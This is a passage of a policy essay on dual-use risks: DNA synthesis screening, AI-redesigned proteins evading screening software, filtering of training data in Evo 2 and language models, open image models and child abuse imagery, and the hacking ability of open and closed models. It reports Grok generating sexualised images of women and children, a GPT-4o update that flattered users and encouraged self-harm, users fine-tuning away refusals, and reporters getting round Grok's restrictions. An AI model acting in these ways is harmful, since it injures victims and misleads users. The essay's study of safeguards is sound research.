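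The duties don't bind companies and private laboratories that take no federal money. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a summary of a report in Science, gives the views of three specialists. Drew Endy of Stanford called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but wasn't sure that NIST would have the money to do its part. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomed the policy but thought some of its terms were vague. Gronvall observed that there are other ways to modify DNA.

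Two bills before Congress would reach further. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined scientists and leaders of American DNA companies in asking for a law, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Gun makers and phone companies have mostly fought such rules, but DNA suppliers have a commercial reason to want them, because a rule that covers everybody stops rivals from undercutting them by skipping the checks. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, warns that the industry may end up shaping its own regulation. She also expects that foreign suppliers who want American customers may adopt American standards without a treaty.

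Screening coverage is still some way from complete. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set a target of more than 80% of suppliers screening both orders and customers by 2030. They also want 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and official disclosures vague enough that a criminal can't tell which companies are careless. They add that DNA should still be cheap and easy for legitimate customers to buy.

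### Proteins that the software missed

Screening software looks for sequences that resemble those of known proteins of concern, but AI can now redesign a protein so that its sequence looks quite different while its shape, and perhaps its function, stay much the same. In a paper in Science in October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and their colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere described using openly available design tools to generate about 76,000 altered versions of 72 proteins of concern. The four screening programs they tested could not reliably detect the altered versions.

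Well before they published, Wittmann and his colleagues had told the government and the screening companies in confidence what they had found. They helped develop fixes, after which the programs caught on average about 97% of the versions that seemed most likely to keep working. Nobody made the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful. The 97% figure also depends on software predictions of which versions would work.

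They also found a way around the problem that had made the compromise fail in 2012. The paper describes the weakness in general terms, and a non-profit called IBBIS holds the sensitive data and methods in tiers, sorted by how dangerous they might be. Researchers who want them must give their name, affiliation and reasons, and reviewers decide whether to grant access. This slows honest scientists down somewhat and gives a small group power over who can check the results. But it keeps the data from anonymous readers while still letting the people who have to fix the weakness know that it exists.

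Design choices in the AI tools can help too. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a trial system from Google DeepMind that puts a hidden mark in AI-generated proteins without stopping them from working. A DNA company that found the mark would know which kind of tool the sequence came from. It would learn much less from finding no mark, because someone who wants to avoid one can use another tool.

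AI software is already good at some specialist tasks in biology, though whether chatbots help novices is a separate question. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents beat the median expert on each of three tasks related to making DNA. It also found that several closed models refused the most sensitive task, while the open-weight ones mostly did not.

### Leaving viruses out of Evo 2

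The developer of an open-weight model can't count on refusals, because users can remove them. The Arc Institute, a research non-profit in California, and its partners tried a different method with Evo 2, an AI model they released in February 2025. They trained it on some nine trillion letters of DNA from all the main branches of life. It can predict whether a mutation is likely to be harmful and can write new sequences. Before training, the developers removed the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals, plants and other complex organisms from the data. They then checked that the finished model did badly on those viruses.

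Most users lose little from this precaution. A doctor who wants to know whether a patient's mutation raises the risk of cancer doesn't need a model that can analyze flu viruses. Vaccine designers lose more, and they are among the people society would most like to help.

They can partly make up the loss by fine-tuning Evo 2 on virus data, but this is also the method's weakness. Later in 2025, James Black, Jassi Pannu and colleagues did this with public data, and the model recovered some of the missing ability. They measured its predictions and did not show that it could design a working virus, but the exclusion clearly does not last against somebody with suitable data, computing power and skill. It will stop many people who lack one of these, and unlike a refusal, it can't be undone with a cleverly worded request.

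Some biosecurity researchers have since proposed controlling access to a narrow range of new, especially sensitive virus data, so that if a developer left it out of a model's training, others would find it harder to add back. Data that is already public would stay public.

### Why biologists seldom call knowledge neutral

Biologists argue bitterly about which experiments are worth the risk, but they seldom defend one by saying that knowledge is neutral. Unlike a gunman's supply of bullets, a contagious virus multiplies in every person it infects. If there is even a small chance of millions of deaths, it doesn't help much to say that whoever released the virus would be to blame.

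Defence against a new pathogen is also slow. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and regulators in Britain and the United States authorised the first vaccines that December, which was extraordinarily fast. The WHO estimates that the pandemic had caused at least three million deaths by the end of that year. By contrast, a software company can often repair a flaw in its encryption within days. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has made a similar point about attack and defence in biology. Microbiologists can fairly answer that people need research on pathogens to build defences, and that a ban that stops work on tuberculosis also harms people. This is an argument for choosing restrictions carefully, and most microbiologists present it that way.

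The restrictions are also easier to enforce because a moderate number of companies make most of the DNA that laboratories buy, and they can screen each order, whereas nobody can check every copy of a cipher or a gun file. Gronvall calls screening only one measure among many, and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparation, which would also help against natural outbreaks. Screening by suppliers may become less effective as bench-top DNA machines get cheaper and more common, so much will depend on whether the checks inside those machines work.

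## Open image models and sexual abuse imagery

The publisher of an open-weight image model can't screen requests the way a DNA supplier screens orders, so its main protection against misuse is choosing which images to train the model on.

Most image generators released since 2022 are diffusion models. In training, a program covers a captioned picture with random speckle and has the model estimate the speckle, using the caption as a clue. After many repetitions, the model can start from pure speckle and remove it step by step until a picture that fits a new caption appears. It learns what a word looks like only from the pictures that came with that word, so a model trained without pictures of horses will draw them badly. But it can combine things that appeared only separately in its training pictures, such as a horse and an astronaut. This worries child-safety specialists, because a model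 trained on both pornography and ordinary pictures of children may be able to produce abuse images even if its training data contained none.

### Stable Diffusion and its training data

Stability AI, a London company, released Stable Diffusion in August 2022 after working on it with researchers in Munich and another company, Runway. Its best-known rivals were closed, but Stable Diffusion was open-weight and ran on a good home computer. The licence prohibited using the model to harm minors, among other things. The standard software blanked out images it classed as sexual, but users could remove that filter.

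The model had learned from parts of LAION-5B, a list of nearly 5.9 billion captioned links to pictures on the web. A German non-profit had compiled the list automatically, and it was far too long to check by hand. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list included links to suspected child abuse images. He began with entries that LAION's software had rated as probably unsafe, and had them compared with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. He found 3,226 suspect entries, roughly one in every 1.8 million on the list, and outside checks confirmed 1,008 of them. The true number was probably higher, since many links were dead by then and fingerprints mainly match images that somebody has already reported.

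Thiel thought these images had probably influenced the model, but had not necessarily added much to what it could already do by combining subjects. LAION withdrew the dataset at once. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version without 2,236 links that child-protection groups had helped it identify.

Stability AI had changed its approach a year before Thiel's report. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, it removed nearly every training picture that a detector flagged as possibly sexual. Emad Mostaque, who then ran the company, told users that an open model couldn't include both children and sexual images. Many users were angry. Some called the filtering censorship and said users should make such choices themselves, and others complained that the new version drew human bodies badly. The filtering had also removed many harmless pictures of people, and two weeks later the company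 released version 2.1 with a much looser filter.

Many people stayed with version 1.5, which Runway had released that October. Runway took down its copy in August 2024, but other copies remained on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found that people were still downloading version 1.5 more than three million times a month. Most of those downloads probably had nothing to do with abuse, but they show that releasing a safer version does little to stop people from using an old one.

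### Counting the images

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which works to get abuse images taken offline, found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026 that met the UK's legal definition of child sexual abuse material, according to bdnews24's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed* (2026). That was 40% more than the total for all of 2025, reported as 4,512 in Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts had recorded age and gender.

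The longer trend is less steady than this suggests. The Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reported 8,029 realistic AI images and videos in 2025, 14% more than the year before. But 3,440 of these were videos, compared with 13 in 2024, according to the foundation's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026). By subtraction, still images fell from about 7,000 in 2024 to about 4,600 in 2025 before rising again. Some offenders may have moved to video as the tools improved, or analysts may have found fewer large collections. The foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* notes that some creators make large sets showing the same child, so finding one set can change the total considerably.

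Children are also reporting fakes of themselves. A British service that helps them get sexual images taken down received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). Not all of those fakes were made with AI.

### Counting the tools

Hawkins and his co-authors at the Oxford Internet Institute counted the fine-tuned image models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site where hobbyists share such models. They found 34,439, which people had downloaded almost 15 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Each was normally named after the real person it was made to depict. Some of these people were barely public figures, and one had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

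The researchers collected 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a newer open model, from Civitai and Hugging Face, and sorted them by hand. They judged that 2,083 were made to depict real people, 96% of them women. They found no sign in the descriptions that any of the people had consented.

This is strong evidence about open weights, because people could make these versions only by downloading the original model and training it further. It is weaker evidence about sexual images, because only 14.5% of the celebrity models were tagged "sexy" and well under 1% were tagged "nude" or "nsfw". Uploaders had a reason to avoid such tags, since Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, but some of the models were surely for harmless fan pictures. For ethical reasons the researchers generated no images, so they couldn't check what the models produced.

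Every image in the IWF's figures is criminal, but the totals don't show which model made it. Other evidence connects some of this material to open models. A British government factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that offenders adapt general models using abuse images or pictures of a particular child, and sell the results. The IWF found one web page with links to models made to depict 128 named victims. A company that kept its weights private could refuse to train such a model, and could report the customer.

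Uploads of AI models for depicting celebrities rose sharply in August 2024, the month Flux came out. Defenders of open models can correctly point out that people faked sexual pictures with photo-editing software long before 2022, but if the older tools had served just as well, one more release should have made little difference. The timing doesn't prove that Flux caused the rise, though by that December 44% of the new Flux add-ons on Civitai were for depicting real people.

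What the hosting sites did also mattered. The Oxford researchers found 799 Stable Diffusion versions of real people on Civitai but only 11 on Hugging Face, and none on either site made for realistic pictures of children. Civitai said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse images. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, it also banned models of real people. Two months later the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. So the ban led to some substitution, but 5,000 is about a seventh of what the Oxford researchers had counted. (Others may have gone to places where nobody was counting.)

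### A closed model with the same problem

Grok, the AI model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, generates images on the company's own computers. At the end of 2025 the social network X, which Musk also owns, let users edit images with Grok in one click. People used this to undress women and children in pictures. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children.

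The estimate for children depends on roughly 100 pictures in a random sample of 20,000, so chance alone could make it wrong by about a fifth in either direction. The group's definition also included people in swimwear or underwear. Many of the pictures would not have met the IWF's legal standard, so the 23,000 can't be compared directly with the IWF's 6,310.

Even so, the episode is strong evidence that keeping weights private is not enough. Grok's developer could see and refuse the requests, but for days it mostly let them through. Putting the tool inside a social network also made misuse easier than downloading a model and learning to run it. But because Grok was closed, the company could still change it, which nobody can do for the copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5. In January 2026 X restricted the feature and said Grok would stop editing real people into revealing clothes. Reporters later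 found ways round the restrictions, and the company could block those too.

A closed service also gives regulators a company to deal with. *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (uktech.news, 2026) reports that Britain's new Act requires chatbots such as Grok to protect users from illegal content, including sexual deepfakes.

### Britain's offence for image generators

British law already prohibited making, possessing or sharing child abuse images, including AI-generated ones, but it did not prohibit possessing a model adapted to make them. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* fills this gap for England and Wales, and the government says the offence will apply in Scotland and Northern Ireland too. The section makes it a crime to "make or adapt a thing for use for creating" such images, or for helping to create them. Possessing, supplying or offering to supply such a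 thing is also an offence, even if nobody has used it to produce an image. A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the offence can cover a file of weights or a website. The maximum sentence is five years.

People accused of possessing a generator have a defence if someone sent it to them unasked and they didn't keep it unreasonably long. People accused of possessing or supplying one also have a defence if they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. Anyone who made or adapted the generator can't use that second defence. There are exceptions for criminal investigations, the intelligence agencies and the communications regulator, Ofcom. A site that hosts users' files commits no offence if it didn't know what a file was and removes it promptly once it finds out. Another part of the Act allows ministers to let suitable organisations possess these generators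 for purposes such as safety testing.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law in April 2026, but in late August its official text still marked this offence as "prospective", meaning not in force. News reports in October nevertheless described such models as already illegal. A related offence in the Act, *Purported intimate image generators*, covers making, adapting or supplying tools for faking intimate images.

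The government says in its factsheet that the child abuse offence "will not criminalise AI developers". The Act contains no specific exemption for developers, but most fall outside the offence because they make general-purpose image models, not models "for use" in creating abuse images. Someone who downloads an ordinary copy of Stable Diffusion doesn't commit this offence, even if he plans to misuse it, though he commits a different one when he makes an illegal image. If he trains his copy on abuse images so that it can create more, he has adapted it and is guilty of this offence before he makes any.

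The case is less clear for models built for adult pornography. Offenders may prefer them, but that alone doesn't show what their makers intended. Prosecutors would have to look at the training images and at each model's name and description, much as the Supreme Court looked at advertising in the Grokster case.

### Miller's test for the model and the variant

A version trained on abuse images plainly meets Miller's test, because the extra training is meant to let the model produce abuse images and has no other reasonable justification. The value claim is false of this model, regardless of who has it or whether they use it.

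The original Stable Diffusion, by contrast, seems to fail the test. It can draw both children and nudes, and the capacity for abuse comes from having both abilities in one model. Each ability has its own justification, since illustrators of children's books need a model that can draw children, and painters and medical illustrators have good reasons to want nudes.

The abuse images in the model's training data had no justification. But Miller's test also requires that they were needed for the harmful function, and they weren't if Thiel is right that the model could have combined the subjects without them. They are closer to Miller's example of the camera that couldn't track a Black man's face, since they showed what the makers had failed to check.

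### Could the developer have done better?

In September 2022 Mostaque told The Verge that people were ultimately responsible for using the technology ethically and legally, which is almost exactly the responsibility claim. The claim has a good deal of support here. Hardly any of the model's users have made abuse images, and those who did broke the law and the licence. Because the weights were public, artists could work without paying a subscription or sending their ideas to a company, and researchers could study how such a model works. After Thiel's report, Stability AI said it hosted only filtered versions and pointed out that it hadn't released version 1.5.

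The reply is that somebody could have cleaned the data before training the model. Software for matching known abuse images had existed since 2009, and LAION's own detector had already marked the part of the list where Thiel started looking. Access to the image fingerprints that the matching software relies on is restricted, so a small non-profit would have needed help, but LAION got that help in 2024. Removing the links did lawful users no harm, and I can't see a good defence for not trying sooner.

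Removing lawful sexual pictures is a harder choice, because lawful users do lose something, as the complaints about version 2.0 showed. People can also put the missing material back by fine-tuning, as they can with the viruses left out of Evo 2 and with data removed from language models. But the removal would still stop some people. Three months after the first release, Stability AI itself decided that the loss to lawful users was worth accepting, but by then other people already had the unfiltered versions on their computers.

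The IWF wants a law requiring companies to build systems that nobody can use to produce abuse images. Taken literally, such a law would probably end the release of capable open image models, since no developer can promise what a model will do after someone else has trained it further. Developers could much more easily comply with a law that required them to remove known abuse images from their training data and test their models before release.

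## Open language models and what their makers can build in

The makers of a language model choose the text it learns from, and they usually also train it to behave in particular ways, such as refusing some requests. People who call the finished weights neutral have to explain why none of these choices gives the model a value, while those who want developers to choose more carefully have to show that the choices still matter once other people have the weights.

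### What the weights contain

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, ask why weights should be dangerous if they are "just arrays of numbers". Joseph Pitt would probably like the question, since no number in a file of weights is labeled "honesty" or "malice", just as none was on his bridge drawing. But people find out what a model is for by running it and seeing what it does, not by reading the numbers.

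An open language model's abilities and behavior depend on decisions the developer makes before release. The developer first collects a huge amount of text and divides it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. A program has the model predict each next token and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. After trillions of tokens, the model has picked up grammar, facts and some ability to reason, but little about subjects missing from the text. The developer then trains it further to improve particular abilities, for example on programming tasks where a computer can check the answer. The developer also trains the model on good and bad replies, so that it tends to be polite, admit uncertainty and decline to help with crimes.

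The value claim is false of a model trained to refuse some requests. A model that won't explain how to poison somebody is slightly less useful to a novelist with an innocent reason for asking, and its makers accept that loss for the sake of safety. Little else would justify the refusal, so it meets Miller's test. The value needn't be one that everybody shares. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025, often avoided questions about the Tiananmen Square killings or gave the government's line. A month later the American company Perplexity published a retrained version that answered them. The two models contain much the same information and differ mainly in what a developer wanted them to say.

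Values that a developer adds this way may not last. Further training can undo a model's refusals, and Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have done this to thousands of open text models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data sometimes weakens a model's safeguards by accident.

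Protections outside the weights are no more reliable. People can leave out a filter, as they could with Stable Diffusion, and licences are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that people used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes, a use the licence prohibited.

A developer also can't correct its own mistakes in copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its closed models, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. It couldn't have done that with downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released that August. People were later downloading that model from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

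### Leaving dangerous biology out

A developer who publishes weights therefore needs safeguards that are hard for others to reverse. One possible safeguard is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data, as the makers of the biology model Evo 2 did with viruses. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on language models.

Researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on all the data. For the others, a program searched each document for terms on a list, such as "pathogen", and passed any document that contained fewer than two. That cleared about 92% of the documents. The strictest filter discarded the rest. In a milder version, a second program checked the flagged documents from the last phase of training and restored those that looked harmless. Filtering used less than 1% as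 much computing power as training.

The researchers tested what the models had learned with a public set of multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless biology that is related to weapons. Each question had four possible answers, so random guessing would score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also prepared a harder test of 1,076 questions in which the model couldn't compare the options.

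On the harder test, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. The researchers tried to teach them the missing biology with up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens, but the models remained substantially resistant. Safeguards that developers add after the main training have typically failed within a few hundred steps of such training.

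This result is impressive, but the filtered models still answered well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. An older kind of safeguard, which scrambles a model's processing of harmful material, helped with this problem, but no combination of defences withstood every attack. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can find the right passage with a search engine could read it themselves. That is only partly reassuring, because a model can also explain the passage to a reader who doesn't understand it.

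They also concede that 300 million tokens is not much. Anyone who can do a little further training can usually do more, so the main obstacle may be finding good material. The test questions and accompanying documents, along with similar sets for other subjects, had cost more than $200,000 to create. A government could easily afford that, but a lone extremist might lack the money or the expertise.

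The models were small, and a multiple-choice test can't show whether a model would help anyone in a laboratory. Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. A model needs particular facts to answer a question about virology, but it can produce abusive text without any specialised facts, and removing abusive text from its training data has not reliably prevented it from doing so. Casper and colleagues add that filtering didn't work for gpt-oss. Developers seldom publish how much they removed, so it is hard to tell whether the problem was filtering itself or only how OpenAI did it.

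### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Dangerous biology makes up a small part of the training text, and most users never need it. Hacking is harder to separate from useful work because people who break into programs and people who repair them look for the same mistakes.

The Chinese company Moonshot tried to separate them in October 2026, when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, which had been at the centre of a political dispute in Washington. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model had become steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training. Moonshot traced this to security material in the training text and security tasks among the practice exercises. It removed both from the version it planned to publish, but kept general programming tasks.

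Moonshot then tested the effect using recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. The model had three attempts to turn each flaw into a working attack.

| Model | Share of hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
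| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

These scores come from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Removing the material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the version that kept the material scored 57 points higher than Kimi K3, and removing it erased only about a sixth of that gain.

The released model is still excellent at programming. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical programming, it scored 65.7%, just behind the closed model Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. This suggests that some of the hacking skill came from material about attacks, but most of it came from general programming ability. A developer probably couldn't remove the remaining hacking skill without making the model worse at finding and fixing ordinary bugs.

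Filtering may be able to do more than this result suggests. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with a great deal of extra training, so the company could leave material out of the later stages but couldn't remove what K3 had already learned. O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the beginning. A model that had never seen any security material might score well below 81%, but it would also be less useful to people who check old software for weaknesses, a group Moonshot says open models can help.

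### Knowledge in a removable part

Filtering sensitive text out of the training data limits what the model can do for every user, including a vaccine laboratory as well as an extortionist. Modular training, which the Los Angeles software company AE Studio and Anthropic worked on in 2026, might avoid this. The developer tries to confine what the model learns from sensitive text to a separate part of the network. It could then publish the weights without that part and offer the complete model to customers it has checked.

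Igor Shilov, Alex Cloud and colleagues, working through Anthropic's fellowship programme, published an experiment along these lines in December 2025. They trained small models on Wikipedia, confined much of the biology to certain weights and then deleted those weights. Restoring the biology took about seven times as much training as it did when a standard method had removed the knowledge from a finished model. The technique also worked fairly well when the researchers had mislabelled some of the biology articles, which matters because nobody can sort trillions of tokens perfectly.

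The models tested had about 250 million weights, less than a ten-thousandth as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Hacking would be a hard test of the method at any model size, because if most of the skill is ordinary programming, it will remain in the part of the network that everyone gets.

### Marginal risk, step by step

People who defend open weights often make the same substitution claim, that the information is already on the internet or that another model would provide it. In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues turned this claim into a six-step procedure in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. The steps are easier to follow with an example, such as criminals who use an open model to write emails that trick office workers into revealing passwords.

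1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. A gang that sends a million identical emails is a different threat from a spy who studies one official for months.

2. Estimate the risk without open models. Criminals already write these emails themselves, copy old ones or get a closed model to help.

3. List the existing defences. Email services block suspicious senders, browsers warn about fake websites, and many employers require a second proof of identity besides a password.

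4. Look for evidence of added risk. A fair experiment compares criminals who have the model with criminals who have a search engine and the other usual tools. Comparing them with people who have no tools at all would exaggerate the difference.

5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the added risk. A filter that checks where an email came from works equally well however persuasive the writing is.

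6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, so that other people can challenge them.

Kapoor and colleagues checked earlier research on seven kinds of misuse against these steps and found that much of it lacked some of the steps. But they thought open image models had made fake sexual pictures a bigger problem.

Someone who fully accepted the substitution claim would expect no added risk at the fourth step. The procedure allows for any answer, which makes it more useful than the slogan. But the answer depends on the comparison, and Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that a shared baseline is often hard to establish. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored nearly 48 points more than Kimi K3 on Moonshot's hacking test, which looks like a large increase if K3 is the baseline. DeepSeek's open model scored higher still, so there is no increase if that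 model is the baseline. In Chicago, Franklin Zimring compared guns with the weapon attackers would probably use instead. The same approach would make DeepSeek's model the baseline here, as long as attackers can get it and run it as easily.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests

OpenAI made comparisons of this kind before it released gpt-oss. Its researchers assumed that somebody would alter the model, so they trained copies to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. This was sensible, because testing the unaltered model would have shown little about what a determined attacker could do with the weights.

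The altered copies did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of risk in both subjects. They were at most slightly more capable in biology than other companies' open models. These results contributed to the decision to publish.

The scores were still high in absolute terms. Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on questions about practical laboratory know-how and troubleshooting. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. The added risk was small partly because other companies had already published similar models. If they had not, the same scores would have been a reason for OpenAI to delay its release.

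### How far open models trail

Closed models can also substitute for open ones, but the developers of closed models can turn criminals away. It therefore matters how soon an open model can do what previously only closed models could.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, estimates how far open models trail closed ones at hacking. The open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis by Barry published by the research group Epoch AI, gives a similar figure for the newer GLM-5.3. For general ability, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026.

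A gap of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. When British and American officials tested Kimi K3 that July, its overall score was 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. They also ran it through a simulated attack on a company's network. It reached step 17 on average, TechInformed reported, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. The officials concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself, once somebody had pointed it at one and given it initial access. (A great many schools and dental practices have networks like that.)

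Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, soon caught up with the closed models of early summer. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported in December that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Neither completed the hardest one. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November, about five months after Anthropic's Mythos 5 came out in June. Leaving out the security material may have held K3.1 Pro back somewhat, but not enough to put it outside the usual range.

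The delay between closed and open models gives defenders some warning. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two closed OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, broke into the institute's most difficult simulated network in every completed run. If the delay stays the same, an open model that can do this may be available to download in the first half of 2027. Companies that run important networks can use the time to improve their security, though they have less time than they did in 2025.

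Kimi K3.1 Pro has around three trillion weights, far too many to run on a home computer. Tse and colleagues conclude that misuse of the largest open models will come mainly from well-resourced groups. Z.AI, one of the organisations behind their framework, makes the GLM models and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the conclusion is probably right for now. It is less reassuring about smaller models, which keep improving, or about groups that can rent powerful computers by the hour.

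### Do models help beginners in biology?

A model can score well on a biology test and still be little help to a beginner in the lab. Two controlled trials published in February 2026 measured how much models helped.

In the first, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Over the summer of 2025, the participants attempted laboratory tasks resembling those involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the main set of tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference too small to be meaningful.

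The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. When Hong and colleagues combined the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, so the models may have more than doubled people's chances or reduced them by about a quarter.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by researchers at the AI data company Scale AI, the biosecurity group SecureBio and elsewhere, tested beginners on biology tasks done at a computer. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The AI group also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores.

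Together, the trials suggest that the models of 2025 were much better at supplying knowledge than at making up for a lack of hands-on skill. This fits American officials' decision to focus on the point at which a biological design becomes a physical thing. But the trials can't establish how dangerous today's open models are, because the best of them are now more capable than the closed models the participants used.

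### Attackers with cheap models

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November 2026 "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

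This evidence gives each side some support. Human hackers could have carried out any one of these attacks, as the substitution claim predicts, and the trade in resold access shows that attackers have alternatives to open weights. But the number of attacks rose when models improved, and it would have had no reason to rise if substitutes had worked just as well. David Morrow's fishing boats are a better comparison than the lone determined killer, because the new equipment made it easier for people to do more of what they were already doing.

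The centre's remark about good security practice matters for the fifth step of the marginal-risk procedure. An organisation that updates its software and checks who is logging in has much less to fear, and the organisations most likely to suffer are those with nobody to do this work. Open models can help with it. Tse and colleagues point out that defenders can adapt these models and run them on their own computers, without sending details of their weaknesses to another company.

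### Ten small increases

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that when releases are judged one at a time, many small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

Suppose, for example, that a certain kind of attack does 100 units of harm a year, and that each new open model raises the harm by 5% over the previous level. The first release raises it to 105, which seems like a minor increase. After the fifth release it is about 128, and after the tenth it is about 163. The ten releases together have raised the harm by 63%, although none raised it by more than 5%.

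The increases are easy to miss because each developer compares its model with what is already available, which leaves out the effect of earlier releases. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other open models had this weakness. So does Moonshot's principle, which Maier describes, that its open models should not extend the limits of hacking ability. Moonshot defended K3.1 Pro by pointing out that it was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Those closed models keep getting better, so a developer could follow the same rule for years while its own models became far more dangerous.

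Supporters of open release can reply that defences improve as well. To use invented figures again, if defenders cut the harm by 5% after each of the ten releases, the total would end up about 2% lower than it began. Such improvement is plausible for software, since a model that finds a flaw can often help repair it, but much less so for new biological viruses.

A fixed baseline would reveal the accumulation. If every developer had to compare its model with what attackers could do on a set date, such as January 2026, the tenth developer in the example would have to report an increase of 63%. It could fairly object that the nine earlier releases had caused most of this. The owner of a fishing boat could make the same complaint about a quota, but the quota might still be necessary to prevent overfishing.

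Setting a limit on the total would be harder for AI than for fish. Officials can count a catch, but most available tests measure what models can do, not how much harm people do with them.

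## The 2026 dispute over releasing model weights

Nobody can take back an open-weight model once its developer has published it, so a government that wants to keep one from criminals has to act before publication. California's legislature tried to do this in 2024. In 2026, officials in Washington considered restricting Chinese models that were already public or soon would be. Opponents of both plans borrowed arguments from earlier disputes over guns and encryption.

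### SB 1047 and the electric motor

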